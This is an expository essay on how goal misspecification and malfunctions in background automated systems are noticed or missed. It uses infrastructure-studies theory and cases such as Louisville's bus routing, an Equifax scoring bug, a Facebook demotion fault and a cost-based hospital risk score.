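# How Misalignment in Background AI Systems Gets Noticed, or Goes Unnoticed

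## What infrastructure research says about unseen systems

A background system is an automated system that affects people who do not operate it and usually do not see its output. Hospitals use such systems to pick out patients for extra care, welfare offices to choose whom to investigate, map companies to route drivers, and social media firms to order the posts in a feed. In many of these systems, engineers choose a quantity to predict, such as next year's medical costs, and the program learns which details in past records predict it. If that quantity is close to what the organisation wants but not the same, the system can do harm for years without crashing or producing a bad performance figure. How people notice such harm is a question for statisticians and AI researchers, but also for infrastructure studies, a field in which sociologists and anthropologists have asked since the 1990s how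 people stop noticing pipes, cables, standards and databases, and what makes them notice again.

A hospital might run a program that gives every patient a risk score, and have a nurse phone those above a cut-off to arrange extra appointments and review their medicines. A patient with diabetes and heart failure scores just below the cut-off, so nobody phones. The patient has never heard of the score and has nothing to complain about, and the nurse sees only the names on the call list. The score may be right, but American hospitals have used a score of this kind that predicted what patients would cost, although it was meant to find the sickest. Neither the patient nor the nurse could tell whether such a score was faulty.

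### Targets, goals and the word "misaligned"

A system's *target* is the measurable quantity its builders set it to predict or optimise, such as cost, clicks or travel time. Its *intended goal* is what the people responsible say it is for, such as finding the sickest patients. *Goal misspecification* is a gap between the two that leads the system to do harm while working as built. A *malfunction* is a departure from the system's specification, such as a coding error that swaps two patients' records. Engineers can find a malfunction by comparing the system with its specification, but this comparison won't reveal goal misspecification, because the mistake is in the specification.

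Ordinary performance checks can miss it too. A common one is *calibration*: a score is calibrated if people given the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. The catch lies in the word "outcome". Write S for the score, G for the patient's group, C for next year's cost and H for the amount of illness. A cost score is calibrated if, for every score s and every group g,

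E[C | S = s, G = g] = s.

Suppose the health system spends an average of r dollars per unit of illness, and r differs between groups. Patients with score s then have an average of s/r units of illness. As an invented example, if r is 1,000 dollars in group A and 800 dollars in group B, patients who score 8,000 have on average 8 units of illness in A and 10 in B. An analyst who compares predicted with actual costs will find a perfect match in both groups. Only someone who measures illness separately from cost will find that the sicker patients in group B get the same place in the queue as the less sick patients in group A.

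AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what people wanted from it, so the term depends on whose goal is meant. A cost score is correctly specified for an insurer setting next year's budget, but it is a bad guide for a nurse deciding who needs a call. Revista IDEES's *Societies in the Automation Era*, an essay that treats AI as a form of infrastructure, gives the example of pedestrian lights with a very short green phase, which keep cars moving but leave older people stranded. Whether those lights work well depends on whether one asks the driver or the pedestrian. The essay makes the general point that AI systems optimise for one goal or value to the detriment of others. Measuring a system against the goal stated by the people responsible for it gives a partial answer to the question of whose goal counts. This holds operators to their own word, but it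 does not cover a system whose stated purpose is itself objectionable, and the people affected may well want to argue about that purpose.

### When infrastructure comes into view

Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder's *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996) is the standard statement of the idea that working systems go unseen. It reports on the Worm Community System, a shared digital library for about 1,400 scientists who worked on the nematode *C. elegans*. Star and Ruhleder were ethnographers on the project team who visited laboratories and watched people work. They defined infrastructure by eight properties. Star's *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (1999) added a ninth, and Martin Paul Eve's *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (2020) reproduces the full list. All nine fit the imagined hospital score fairly well.

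| Property | Meaning | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other structures and technologies | The score is one field in the patient-records software |
| Transparency | It supports a task without anyone rebuilding it each time | The nurse opens a ready-made call list |
| Reach or scope | It extends beyond one event or site | Many hospitals buy the same score |
| Learned as part of membership | Insiders take it for granted; strangers have to study it | Staff know what a high score means; patients do not |
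| Links with conventions of practice | It shapes habits, and habits shape it | Doctors' ways of recording visits feed the score |
| Embodiment of standards | It plugs into other systems in a standard way | The score reads standard diagnosis codes |
| Built on an installed base | It inherits the strengths and limits of what was there before | The data come from billing |
| Becomes visible upon breakdown | Failure brings it to people's notice | Staff think about the score on the day the list fails to arrive |
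| Fixed in modular increments (added in 1999) | Nobody changes it from above or all at once | Vendor, hospital and insurer each control a part |

Later writers quote the property "becomes visible upon breakdown" most. Star and Ruhleder's examples are a server that goes down, a bridge that washes out and a power blackout. All three are malfunctions, and the people who notice them are those who were relying on the infrastructure just before it failed.

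Their own case, the Worm Community System, failed without breaking down. Over three years, the ethnographers interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists at 25 laboratories. Most respondents liked the system and found it easy to use, but most had not signed on. Star (2002), in *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, added that some biologists claimed to use it when they did not, and that some showed it to the evaluators and then went back to their familiar tools. The system would have scored well on a satisfaction survey, and it took observation in the laboratories to discover the problem. These biologists were users who could quietly switch to something else, as many did, whereas a patient below the cut-off cannot.

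Star and Ruhleder also argued that a system is infrastructure only in relation to what particular people do. A cook relies on the city water supply to make dinner, a plumber works on the household pipes, and a city planner treats the water system as a variable in an equation. Star and Ruhleder therefore asked "when", rather than "what", is an infrastructure. Star's 1999 article applied this idea to exclusion, using the example of a staircase that one person can climb but a wheelchair user cannot. By 2002 Star was putting it more bluntly, writing that "one person's infrastructure is another's brick wall" and giving the example of blind people, who had to work around the web's graphics.

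This is more useful for background systems than the remark about breakdown, because it implies that the people a system fails know about its defects. A wheelchair user knows that stairs are an obstacle even when the stairs are intact. But Star's obstacles are all perceptible to the people they obstruct, whereas the low-scoring patient was blocked without noticing. Such a patient is an *affected non-user*, a person harmed by a system whose operator has no account, complaint or measurement for them. Star's distinction between the people a system supports and the people it blocks needs this addition, because people learn nothing from being blocked unless they can tell that something blocked them.

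### Looking on purpose

Researchers can also choose to study a background system without waiting for it to fail. Geoffrey Bowker, a historian of information systems, called this *infrastructural inversion* in 1994. Star and Ruhleder describe it as a switch of figure and ground, in which the investigator stops treating the system as the setting for people's actions and tries to explain changes in the system itself. One of their examples is a history by JoAnne Yates in which the file folder is central to changes in how American firms managed and controlled their work.

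Star did this with the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's list of codes for illnesses and causes of death. The list runs to more than 2,000 pages, and hospitals, insurers and statistical offices all depend on it. Star read it closely and found codes for falling from a car or a commode but none for falling from an elephant. It had a code for addiction to absinthe but none for addiction to sniffing petrol, a serious problem among urban Aboriginal youth in Australia. Officials use the codes to allocate aid and follow epidemics, so people whose problem has no code may not get help. When a code is missing, the clerk picks the nearest one and the form still goes through. This example shows that infrastructure research is relevant to scores as well as to bridges and pipes, because Star was already studying categories used out of sight to classify people.

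An anecdote in the same article comes closer still to goal misspecification. Star invited a young Dutch researcher to submit a paper to a journal that Star helped edit. He thought the journal a good fit, but it was not on his department's list of approved journals. The department wanted papers in journals that the science citation index counted, so that it could show government funders with numbers that its research had impact. In the terms used here, the target was publication in indexed journals and the intended goal was influential research. Star judged the barrier "inherently conservative", since new and interdisciplinary journals tend to be missing from such an index. Nothing in the arrangement had malfunctioned, and Star learned of the gap because the researcher happened to explain his refusal and Star then asked how a journal gets into the index.

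Inversion depends on access, though. Star could read the classification because the World Health Organization publishes it, but a score's formula may belong to a vendor. Reading the formula would not be enough anyway, since a formula that predicts cost well looks sensible until someone compares it with data on illness. Inverting a scoring system therefore requires data on outcomes as well as documents.

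### Arguments against the breakdown idea

The anthropologist Brian Larkin thinks the emphasis on invisibility is a mistake. In *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure* (2013), he rejects Star's phrase "by definition invisible" as a "flatly untenable" description of infrastructure in general. Governments often build infrastructure to be seen. At the launch of Indonesia's Palapa satellite, President Suharto held a ceremonial dagger with the launch button set among its jewels. In one Mumbai slum, residents knew their two water pipes by the political parties whose politicians had supplied them. Larkin sees invisibility as one end of a range, with spectacle at the other, and thinks researchers should ask who makes a system visible or invisible, and why.

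Star had conceded part of this eleven years earlier. In the 2002 article, she accepts the picture of infrastructure as an invisible background for most everyday purposes, but calls it "too shallow and too absolute" for studying the people a system does not serve. So the disagreement is narrower than Larkin's wording suggests. The remaining part is still useful because it treats invisibility as something people arrange rather than a natural property. For example, when a vendor advertises a risk score to hospital managers and the hospital never mentions it to patients, they have made the same system visible to the managers and invisible to the patients.

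AI is now at both ends of Larkin's range at once, because people in a town can know exactly where the servers are without knowing which residents they score. Sloane (2026), in *"Predicted" Author Mona Sloane on AI's Vision for Society*, observed that American communities have begun to argue about AI as infrastructure because of data centres' noise and their effect on utility bills and house prices. Sloane welcomes the argument but worries that the scale of construction distracts people from how far prediction has become a way of organising health care, education and the labour market.

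Mark Thomas Young, a philosopher of technology, accepts that working systems go unnoticed but doubts that their failures teach much. Young (2021), in *Now You See It (Now You Don't)*, distinguished the idea that a technology's function comes from how people designed and produced it from the idea that function is a process people keep going through constant maintenance and repair. Users and maintainers therefore relate differently to the same system. A blackout shows users that the power is off but reveals little of the daily work that normally keeps it on. Young wants researchers to study that work instead of waiting for failures. Stephen Graham and Nigel Thrift made a related argument in 2007, which *The Anthropological Study of Infrastructure* summarises as the view that breakdown is the default state of infrastructure and repair is a chance to learn and adapt. Young and Coeckelbergh (2024),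 in *Keeping Things Going*, tried to set an agenda for a philosophy of maintenance.

This advice is good for background systems but incomplete. The people who retrain a model and repair its data feeds see things that neither nurses nor patients see, and they are likely to spot a malfunction early. But maintainers keep a system working as specified. An engineer who checks every month that a score still predicts cost, and corrects it when it drifts, is maintaining the wrong target. Maintainers can detect a misspecified goal only if someone has given them a measure of the intended one.

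John Seberger and Bowker approached the matter from the user's side and coined the word *hyper-functionality* for a state in which infrastructure becomes visible through its effects on the people using it, whether or not anything has malfunctioned. They began with a smartphone message that had left one of them with a sense of absurdity. They allow that the location data behind the message may have been faulty, but from the owner's position nothing had broken, because the phone did what it was designed to do with the data it had. They then used the idea to interpret reactions to Facebook's role in the 2016 American presidential election.

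Of these arguments, hyper-functionality is the strongest objection to the simple version of Star and Ruhleder's claim, because it shows that infrastructure can become visible without breaking down. It also fits goal misspecification better than the blackout does. But it still requires someone to have the unsettling experience. Facebook's users could see their feed and find it strange, while the patient whom no nurse called never encountered the score.

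### Harm that no single case shows

Even a patient who knew about the score and could get an explanation of it might learn little. Jaume-Palasi (2019), in *Why we are failing to understand the societal impact of artificial intelligence*, argued that assessments of AI look for damage to individuals, whereas problematic systems mostly disadvantage groups without damage that is visible in any individual case. Jaume-Palasi regards this as a familiar difficulty with infrastructure, whose effects can be seen only by looking at the whole. According to Revista IDEES's essay, an algorithm sorts people by their similarities into very fine groups that often match no recognised social category, so a person may belong to a disadvantaged group without knowing that the group exists.

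Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the score is applied to 100 equally ill patients from group A and 100 from group B. It puts 20 patients from A and 12 from B on the call list, so 80 in A and 88 in B get no call. Each of those 88 is in the same position as the 80 in A, ill but below the cut-off, like most of their group. Equal treatment would have put eight more patients from B on the list, but nobody can say which eight. A doctor who reviewed the 88 files one at a time could find every decision defensible. The harm appears only when someone compares 12 with 20, which requires both groups' records.

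An essay in Revista IDEES describes software that police in several German states have used to predict burglaries from anonymous data about the type of crime, the method and the place. Data-protection authorities allowed it because it processed no personal data and so fell outside their remit. The essay leaves open whether such software could change a district by sending more patrols to poorer areas, leading residents who can afford it to move away, and gives no evidence that this has happened. If it did, there would be no individual file to review, and no resident could point to a decision about themselves. The gap in oversight exists either way, because a regulator whose powers depend on personal data has no occasion to examine effects on a neighbourhood.

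The argument has limits, because some harms of background systems fall on identifiable people who know that something has gone wrong, even if they cannot say what. Examples include a family under investigation and a resident whose quiet street has filled with through traffic. Whether individual complaints or comparisons between groups reveal a problem has to be checked case by case.

### Three dates for each case

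A system that works as built, but towards the wrong goal, may have no breakdown to reveal it. Infrastructure research suggests several people who might notice the problem: someone who runs into an obstacle the system creates, a maintainer, a user who finds the output strange, or an outsider who investigates using data. The research does not establish which of them tends to notice, or how long it takes.

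Answering that from real cases requires a record of when people knew what. "Discovery" is too vague a term for this, because a resident may complain years before a statistician proves there is a problem, and the operator may change nothing for years after the proof. The record therefore needs three separate dates: the first complaint, the proof, and the operator's change.

- *First warning*: the earliest recorded statement by anyone that the system does, or would do, the wrong thing. It can come before the system goes into use, and the person who gives it need not have proof.
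- *Demonstration*: the first evidence strong enough that the operator or independent experts accept that the problem exists.
- *Correction*: the date on which the operator changed or withdrew the system because of the problem. A replacement for unrelated reasons does not count, and some cases have no correction.

The time from the start of use to the first warning measures how long a problem went unnoticed, at least on the record. The time from warning to demonstration measures how long it took to convince anyone who could judge, and the time from demonstration to correction measures how long it took to act. If the first delay is long, people need better ways to detect problems, whereas a long delay after the demonstration means someone needs the power or the duty to change the system.

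This record is biased in two ways. People who noticed a problem early and told only a neighbour or a colleague are missing from it, so the problem may have been noticed before the first recorded warning. The record also omits systems whose misspecification nobody has ever noticed, so it probably makes such problems look easier to find than they are.

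## Three malfunctions: Louisville's school buses, Equifax's credit scores, a Facebook filter

Star and Ruhleder held that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down, so plain malfunctions should be easy to notice. Yet of three recent ones, the public noticed only one right away. When new school bus routes failed in Louisville, Kentucky, on 9 August 2023, parents knew the same day. In March 2022, the American credit bureau Equifax began selling wrong credit scores, and in October 2021, Facebook's feed began spreading posts that it was supposed to push down. Both companies fixed their faults before the public heard of them.

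### Louisville's bus routes

In August 2023, Jefferson County Public Schools, the Louisville district, had about 93,000 students, of whom about 63,000 were entitled to a bus. The district was short of drivers, so in 2021 it had hired AlphaRoute, whose software plans bus routes and school start times together, to design a system that needed fewer drivers. The new routes and start times began on the first day of the 2023–24 school year, along with a plan that gave more families a choice between a school near home and one farther away. Students already enrolled could stay at their schools, so for some years the buses would have to serve both the old and new school boundaries.

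The district commissioned a review of what followed, Prismatic's *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*. It reproduces the questionnaire in which AlphaRoute asked for the district's objective and limits. The district wanted to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", and gave as examples later starts for teenagers, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note in reply began "reduce bus count". Prismatic criticised the company for ignoring the crowding and the long rides, but the district had signed the contract to cope with its driver shortage, so AlphaRoute had not invented the aim of using fewer buses. The target was the number of buses, while the intended goal was to get students to school on time, in tolerable conditions, with the drivers available.

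Students' time entered the plan as a set of limits, and AlphaRoute tightened or stretched most of them. These are the figures for the first scenario the district asked for. (Magnet schools are specialised schools that draw students from across the district.)

| Allowance | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time per stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time per student getting on or off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
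| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before afternoon dismissal | Ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Longest ride | Once 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

On an invented run with 12 stops and 48 students, boarding would take 12 × 60 + 48 × 10 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, by the district's figures and 10 minutes by AlphaRoute's. If the district's figures were right, the bus would reach its first school 10 minutes behind plan. Most buses then had at least two more runs that morning, mainly for schools that started an hour apart, so the delay could grow to 20 and then 30 minutes, less whatever the five-minute waits absorbed. In the afternoon, more than half the buses had four or five runs, while drivers had been used to two. Those figures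 are uncertain, though, because Prismatic took the question marks as a sign that the district's representative did not know what boarding allowances the district was then using.

The district had run 770 routes in 2021–22, and AlphaRoute's plan of July 2023 used 567 buses, about a quarter fewer. To reduce the number, the plan gave most buses different runs in the morning and afternoon. In nearly a quarter of the afternoon assignments, it also had one bus collect students from two or more schools that let out at the same minute, so some students were bound to wait. The district had accepted pick-ups as late as 40 minutes after dismissal. Some of its staff believed they had told AlphaRoute that this was for exceptions only, but the company treated it as generally acceptable in its drafts. When a program minimises the number of buses, picking students up before the limit doesn't improve its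 result, so an allowance meant for exceptions easily becomes the normal schedule.

On 9 August, 68% of the morning arrivals recorded by satellite tracking came after the starting bell. The share rose from 45% for schools starting at 7:40 to 82% for those starting at 9:40, as one would expect if delays carried over from run to run. In the afternoon, 16% of arrivals came more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Prismatic warned that the tracking data may include some false alarms because the district had not set up the software properly, but doubted that these could explain all the late arrivals. Some students got home at nearly 10 p.m., according to WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service*. The district cancelled the next day's classes and kept extending the closure. Younger students returned on 18 August and high school students on 21 August (WDRB, 2023).

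People inside the district had foreseen much of this. When the final routes arrived around 17 July, the coordinators who ran the bus depots found students missing from them, late buses and runs that were too long. This first warning came about three weeks before the breakdown, from people who knew bus schedules and the local roads. In a later survey, 77% of principals said they had "many concerns" on first seeing the routes. Several days before school opened, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. Until the final routes arrived, the planners had largely kept the transportation department out of the process. Its director had asked months earlier to join the planning team, and the district had refused.

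#### A wrong objective or poor execution?

AlphaRoute blamed changes made after it handed over the plan. It counted about 5,000 stops that the district had added without updating travel times on some routes. Prismatic replied that the district had needed at least some of those stops to repair the plan, which had left out most of two schools, day-care centres, and stops for about 1,500 students who had stayed at their old schools. Prismatic's estimates for these and other repairs add up to roughly 5,000 stops, although neither the company nor the district could say exactly why staff had added each one.

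AlphaRoute's chief executive told Louisville Public Media (2024) that the company delivered a final product in May and that the district then asked for an entirely new one with new data. The lead reviewer answered that the May files were incomplete and meant only for checking where stops would go. The district's managers also disputed parts of the review, but they accepted 16 of its 17 recommendations, Louisville Public Media reported.

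The missing schools and students were malfunctions, because nobody wanted a plan without them. The late delivery and the exclusion of the transportation staff were management failures. The tight timings look more like goal misspecification, because they made a plan with few buses easier to find but harder for drivers to carry out. A better-informed plan with the same goal of using fewer buses might have worked. Anne Arundel County in Maryland has slightly more eligible students than Louisville, spread over a larger area, and needs only 519 buses. Its planners measured how many students actually rode, and assigned more students to each bus than it could hold because some never turn up. Louisville's plan appears to have used a list of everyone eligible. Estimating how much each cause contributed would require rerunning the plan with measured boarding times and passenger counts.

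The Louisville case is therefore less purely a malfunction than it first appears. Parents still noticed the late buses, because their children waited just as long whether the delay was intended or not.

### Equifax's credit scores

Equifax is one of three large American companies that keep records, called *credit reports*, of how people repay their debts. A *credit score* is a number that a formula calculates from facts drawn from the report, called *attributes*, such as whether someone has ever been 60 days late on a credit card payment. Lenders use the score to decide whether to lend and at what rate.

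According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax put "test code" into live use when it changed the code on one of its scoring servers on 17 March 2022. From then until 8 April, some scoring models calculated date-based attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date was in the past, an old missed payment would look more recent than it was, and one from last month might not be counted, so the error could lower or raise a score.

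According to Equifax's own analysis, the scores of more than 600,000 people fell by at least 10 points, and those of 139,000 by at least 25. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have been offered worse credit terms as a result. Someone at Equifax presumably knew about the error by 8 April, when it ended. Neither the CFPB's findings on the error nor Equifax's 2026 statement mentions a borrower or lender who reported it. *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026) reports that Equifax publicly admitted the error in August 2022, almost four months after it ended. By then, most people who had applied for a loan during those three weeks would have had the lender's decision.

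In January 2025, the CFPB issued an order finding that Equifax had failed to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and had treated consumers unfairly. It set a $15 million penalty, which also covered many failures in handling disputes. Equifax consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

In August 2026, lawyers in a class action asked a federal judge to approve a $100 million settlement for about 4 million people. The lawyers called it by far the largest class settlement under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law on the accuracy of credit records. That is $25 each before legal costs if everyone claims, and more if fewer do. Equifax denies breaking the law. In a statement carried by 95.5 WSB's *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score error in 2022* (2026), the company added that the vast majority of scores had not changed, many had risen, and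 the error had not altered the information in credit reports.

Most scores could have stayed the same even though 600,000 fell by 10 points or more, so the dispute is mainly about liability. The company's point about credit reports also helps explain why the error was so hard to see. American law entitles people to dispute mistakes in their files, and Equifax handles about 765,000 such disputes a month. But a suspicious borrower who checked the file would have found every account and payment recorded correctly. The wrong date was on a server, in a calculation the borrower could not inspect.

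A second coding error that month did reach the files, duplicating debts in collection that people had already disputed in 46,400 of them. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but was still removing duplicates in November. During the clean-up it found another 10,000, some dating back as far as January 2020. The people affected could in principle have spotted these in their credit reports, and perhaps some did, but the CFPB credits the discovery to Equifax's own search.

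### Facebook's demotion fault

Facebook removes some posts and *demotes* others, leaving them on the site but lower in people's feeds, where fewer people see them. It demotes posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers have repeatedly caught spreading false information, and posts that its software suspects of breaking the rules. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) drew on a leaked internal report to describe how demotion stopped working properly.

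In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. Accounts marked as repeat offenders were gaining views, by as much as 30%, when they should have been losing them. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then came back several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, about five months after they first noticed the surge. They also learned that the feed had failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The fault had been in the software since 2019, at least 21 months before the surge, but had no noticeable effect during that time.

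Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the fault but disputed its importance. A spokesman told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, that these coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics", and that the fault had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics. The Star's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) reported that Meta also called the story "vastly overstated". Meta told Silicon Republic that the fault had affected very few views, because most posts are not eligible for demotion, and that warning labels and removals had kept working.

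The leaked report put up to half of all feed views at potential risk. This could be consistent with "very few" if half of all views passed through the faulty step but only a small fraction contained a post that it should have demoted. The published figures do not show whether that was the case. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, pointed out that the leaked report did not specify how many posts and views were affected, and a 30% rise means little without the number it started from. Meta's claim to have fixed the fault quickly holds only if the time is counted from when engineers found the cause.

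### Why only the buses caused an outcry

| | Harm began | First known sign | Public learned | Operator fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | 9 August 2023 | Coordinators and principals read the routes, July 2023 | 9 August 2023 | Only in part by early 2024 |
| Equifax | 17 March 2022 | Someone at the company, presumably by 8 April 2022 | August 2022 | 8 April 2022 |
| Facebook | October 2021 | Engineers saw a surge, October 2021 | 31 March 2022, from a leak | 11 March 2022 |

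Louisville's bus failure was the one everybody saw, and it took the longest to repair. In December 2023, two-thirds of the city's principals still rated transport "much worse" than the year before, and the district later decided to stop busing magnet students. Equifax and Facebook had a correct version of their code to aim for, but Louisville had no working plan for its new start times and school choices, and too few drivers to return to its old plan. Public attention got the schools closed within a day but could not fix the driver shortage.

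Parents in Louisville could tell that the output was wrong because they knew when school started, when the bus was due, and that a child should be home before 10 p.m. A borrower whose score came out at 660 instead of 685 had nothing to check it against. The number looked ordinary to the lender, and a refusal or an expensive loan could have had many other causes. Facebook's users saw the feed, but a false post in it looked no different from the false posts they had seen before. To detect the fault, they would have had to know how far down the post belonged. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's team for protecting elections and civic debate, asked "How would we even know?" when he spoke to The Verge about such faults.

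Facebook's engineers could tell that something was wrong because fact-checkers had already marked certain accounts. The company's rule was that those accounts should lose views, so any rise in their views was an error, whatever else was happening in the feed. The engineers noticed a rise in October, but it did not lead them to the cause.

The number of people harmed explains less than one might expect about how noticeable a malfunction is. Equifax lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points, almost ten times the number of children entitled to a bus in Louisville. But those people lived all over the country, and the error mattered to them only if a lender asked for their score in those three weeks. Louisville's delays all hit one district on one day, and staff at each school with a late bus could count the children still waiting.

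Those staff and parents could also compare notes. One late bus may have had a flat tyre, but parents who hear of other late buses from neighbours, and principals who hear of them from other principals, soon conclude that the plan is at fault. Comparing notes works only when people know roughly how similar their results should be. Borrowers seldom discuss their scores, and two who did would expect them to differ because their debts differ. Two Facebook users would likewise expect different feeds.

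The right comparison can reveal an error even to someone who doesn't know the correct answer. Equifax reached its figure of 600,000 by analysing how far the faulty code had shifted people's scores. A borrower shown two scores for the same day, one calculated with the code's fixed date and one with the real date, would have spotted the problem immediately, but only Equifax could calculate both.

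## A US health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Engineers fixed the faults at Equifax and Facebook by making the code work as intended. That would not have fixed Impact Pro, a program that American hospitals and insurers have used to choose patients for extra care. Its maker built it to predict what patients would cost, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. But Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

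### How the score chose patients

The extra care, known as *high-risk care management*, gives people with several chronic illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments to try to prevent emergencies. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals offer them to few patients and use a score to identify those patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Optum, part of the insurance company UnitedHealth Group, sells Impact Pro, software that produces such a score. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), hospitals adopted such software to cope with new insurance contracts that made them bear some of the financial risk of their patients' care.

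The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicts the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied ranked patients by this prediction and automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent their primary care doctor some background information and asked whether the patient would benefit.

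The score was meant to find the patients whom the programme would help most, but it predicted their cost in the next year. Developers arrived at cost through two substitutions. The first was need for benefit. Measuring benefit means comparing the same person's health with and without the programme, which past records don't allow, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The second was cost for need, because need is hard to put into a single number. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), that cost sums up a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. The choice was reasonable on its face, since sick people usually cost more and hospitals also hoped that the programmes would save money.

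### What the hospital's records showed

The researchers found the problem by accident. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reported that they were studying the effects of care programmes when they noticed something odd during routine checks of a large hospital's data. The data covered insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White.

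For each patient, the researchers had the score, the claims behind it, and medical records for the year that the score was meant to predict. This allowed them to take Black and White patients with the same score and compare how ill they turned out to be. In the notation used earlier, with S for the score, G for the group and H for the amount of illness, a score that treats equally ill people alike should satisfy, for every score s,

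E[H | S = s, G = Black] = E[H | S = s, G = White].

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same Impact Pro score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of conditions treats mild and severe cases alike, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

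To estimate how many places in the programme this affected, they ran a simulation that compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, the two swapped places. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

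The second figure is the study's most quoted result, but it is probably higher than a better score would achieve. The simulation relied on how ill patients actually were in the year being predicted, which can't be known in advance. It also swapped patients only between the two groups, so a very sick White patient below the line never took the place of a healthier White patient above it. When the researchers trained a program to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top 3%.

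### Two equally ill patients

Two invented patients, Ann and Beth, show how the gap between cost and illness affects who gets selected. Both have the same five chronic conditions. Ann lives near a clinic, sees specialists, and had a planned operation last year. Beth works shifts, has no car, and often misses appointments until a flare-up takes her to the emergency department. Ann's care costs $6,200 a year per condition, and Beth's costs $5,400.

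Both women's claims list the same diagnoses, but Beth's list fewer procedures and lower costs. In the program's training data, people with claims like Beth's went on to cost less, so the program predicts 5 × $6,200 = $31,000 for Ann and 5 × $5,400 = $27,000 for Beth. If the 97th percentile falls at $30,000, the hospital automatically puts Ann forward. Beth is among the 42% of patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, whose names go to their doctors.

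A year later, Ann's care has cost 31,000 dollars and Beth's 27,000, exactly as predicted. To pass the cutoff, Beth would have needed a sixth condition, which would have raised her predicted cost to 32,400 dollars.

In the hospital's data, Black patients were more often in Beth's position. They cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when the researchers also matched the specific conditions. Less of the spending went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, from transport, work and child care to distrust of doctors and discrimination by them, but could not tell from their data how much each contributed. Predicting cost more accurately would not remove the bias, whatever the reasons for the difference in spending.

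### Why patients, doctors and accuracy tests missed it

Like most patients, Beth would not have known about the score. Her doctor knew about the referral and could have enrolled her, but doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled in the programme. Picking patients at random at each score level, at the actual enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%. By the researchers' own test, that difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%.

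Doctors read files one at a time, so they could not see that Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a case in which doctors had much better feedback and still did not recognise the problem. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. In a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

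An administrator who checked for racial bias by counting the Black patients the score selected would have been wrongly reassured. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, and their average score was slightly higher than White patients'. They also cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. The score appeared to favour them because they were sicker on average, but it still rated them lower than their illnesses warranted. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, warn against judging medical algorithms by the share of each group they select, since groups can differ in need. They accept the objection to the cost score because that objection concerns patients' actual illness.

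The industry's accuracy tests measured how closely models predicted actual costs, which was the wrong measure for this purpose. *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016) tested more than 40 models, including versions of Impact Pro, on the claims of a million people for the Society of Actuaries, the American professional body for insurance mathematicians. Impact Pro's best version explained 20.7% of the variation in the next year's costs, close to the 22.0% explained by the best model with the same kinds of input. The study also calculated *predictive ratios* (a group's average predicted cost divided by its average actual cost) for groups defined by illness, age and sex, level of spending, insurance benefits and region.

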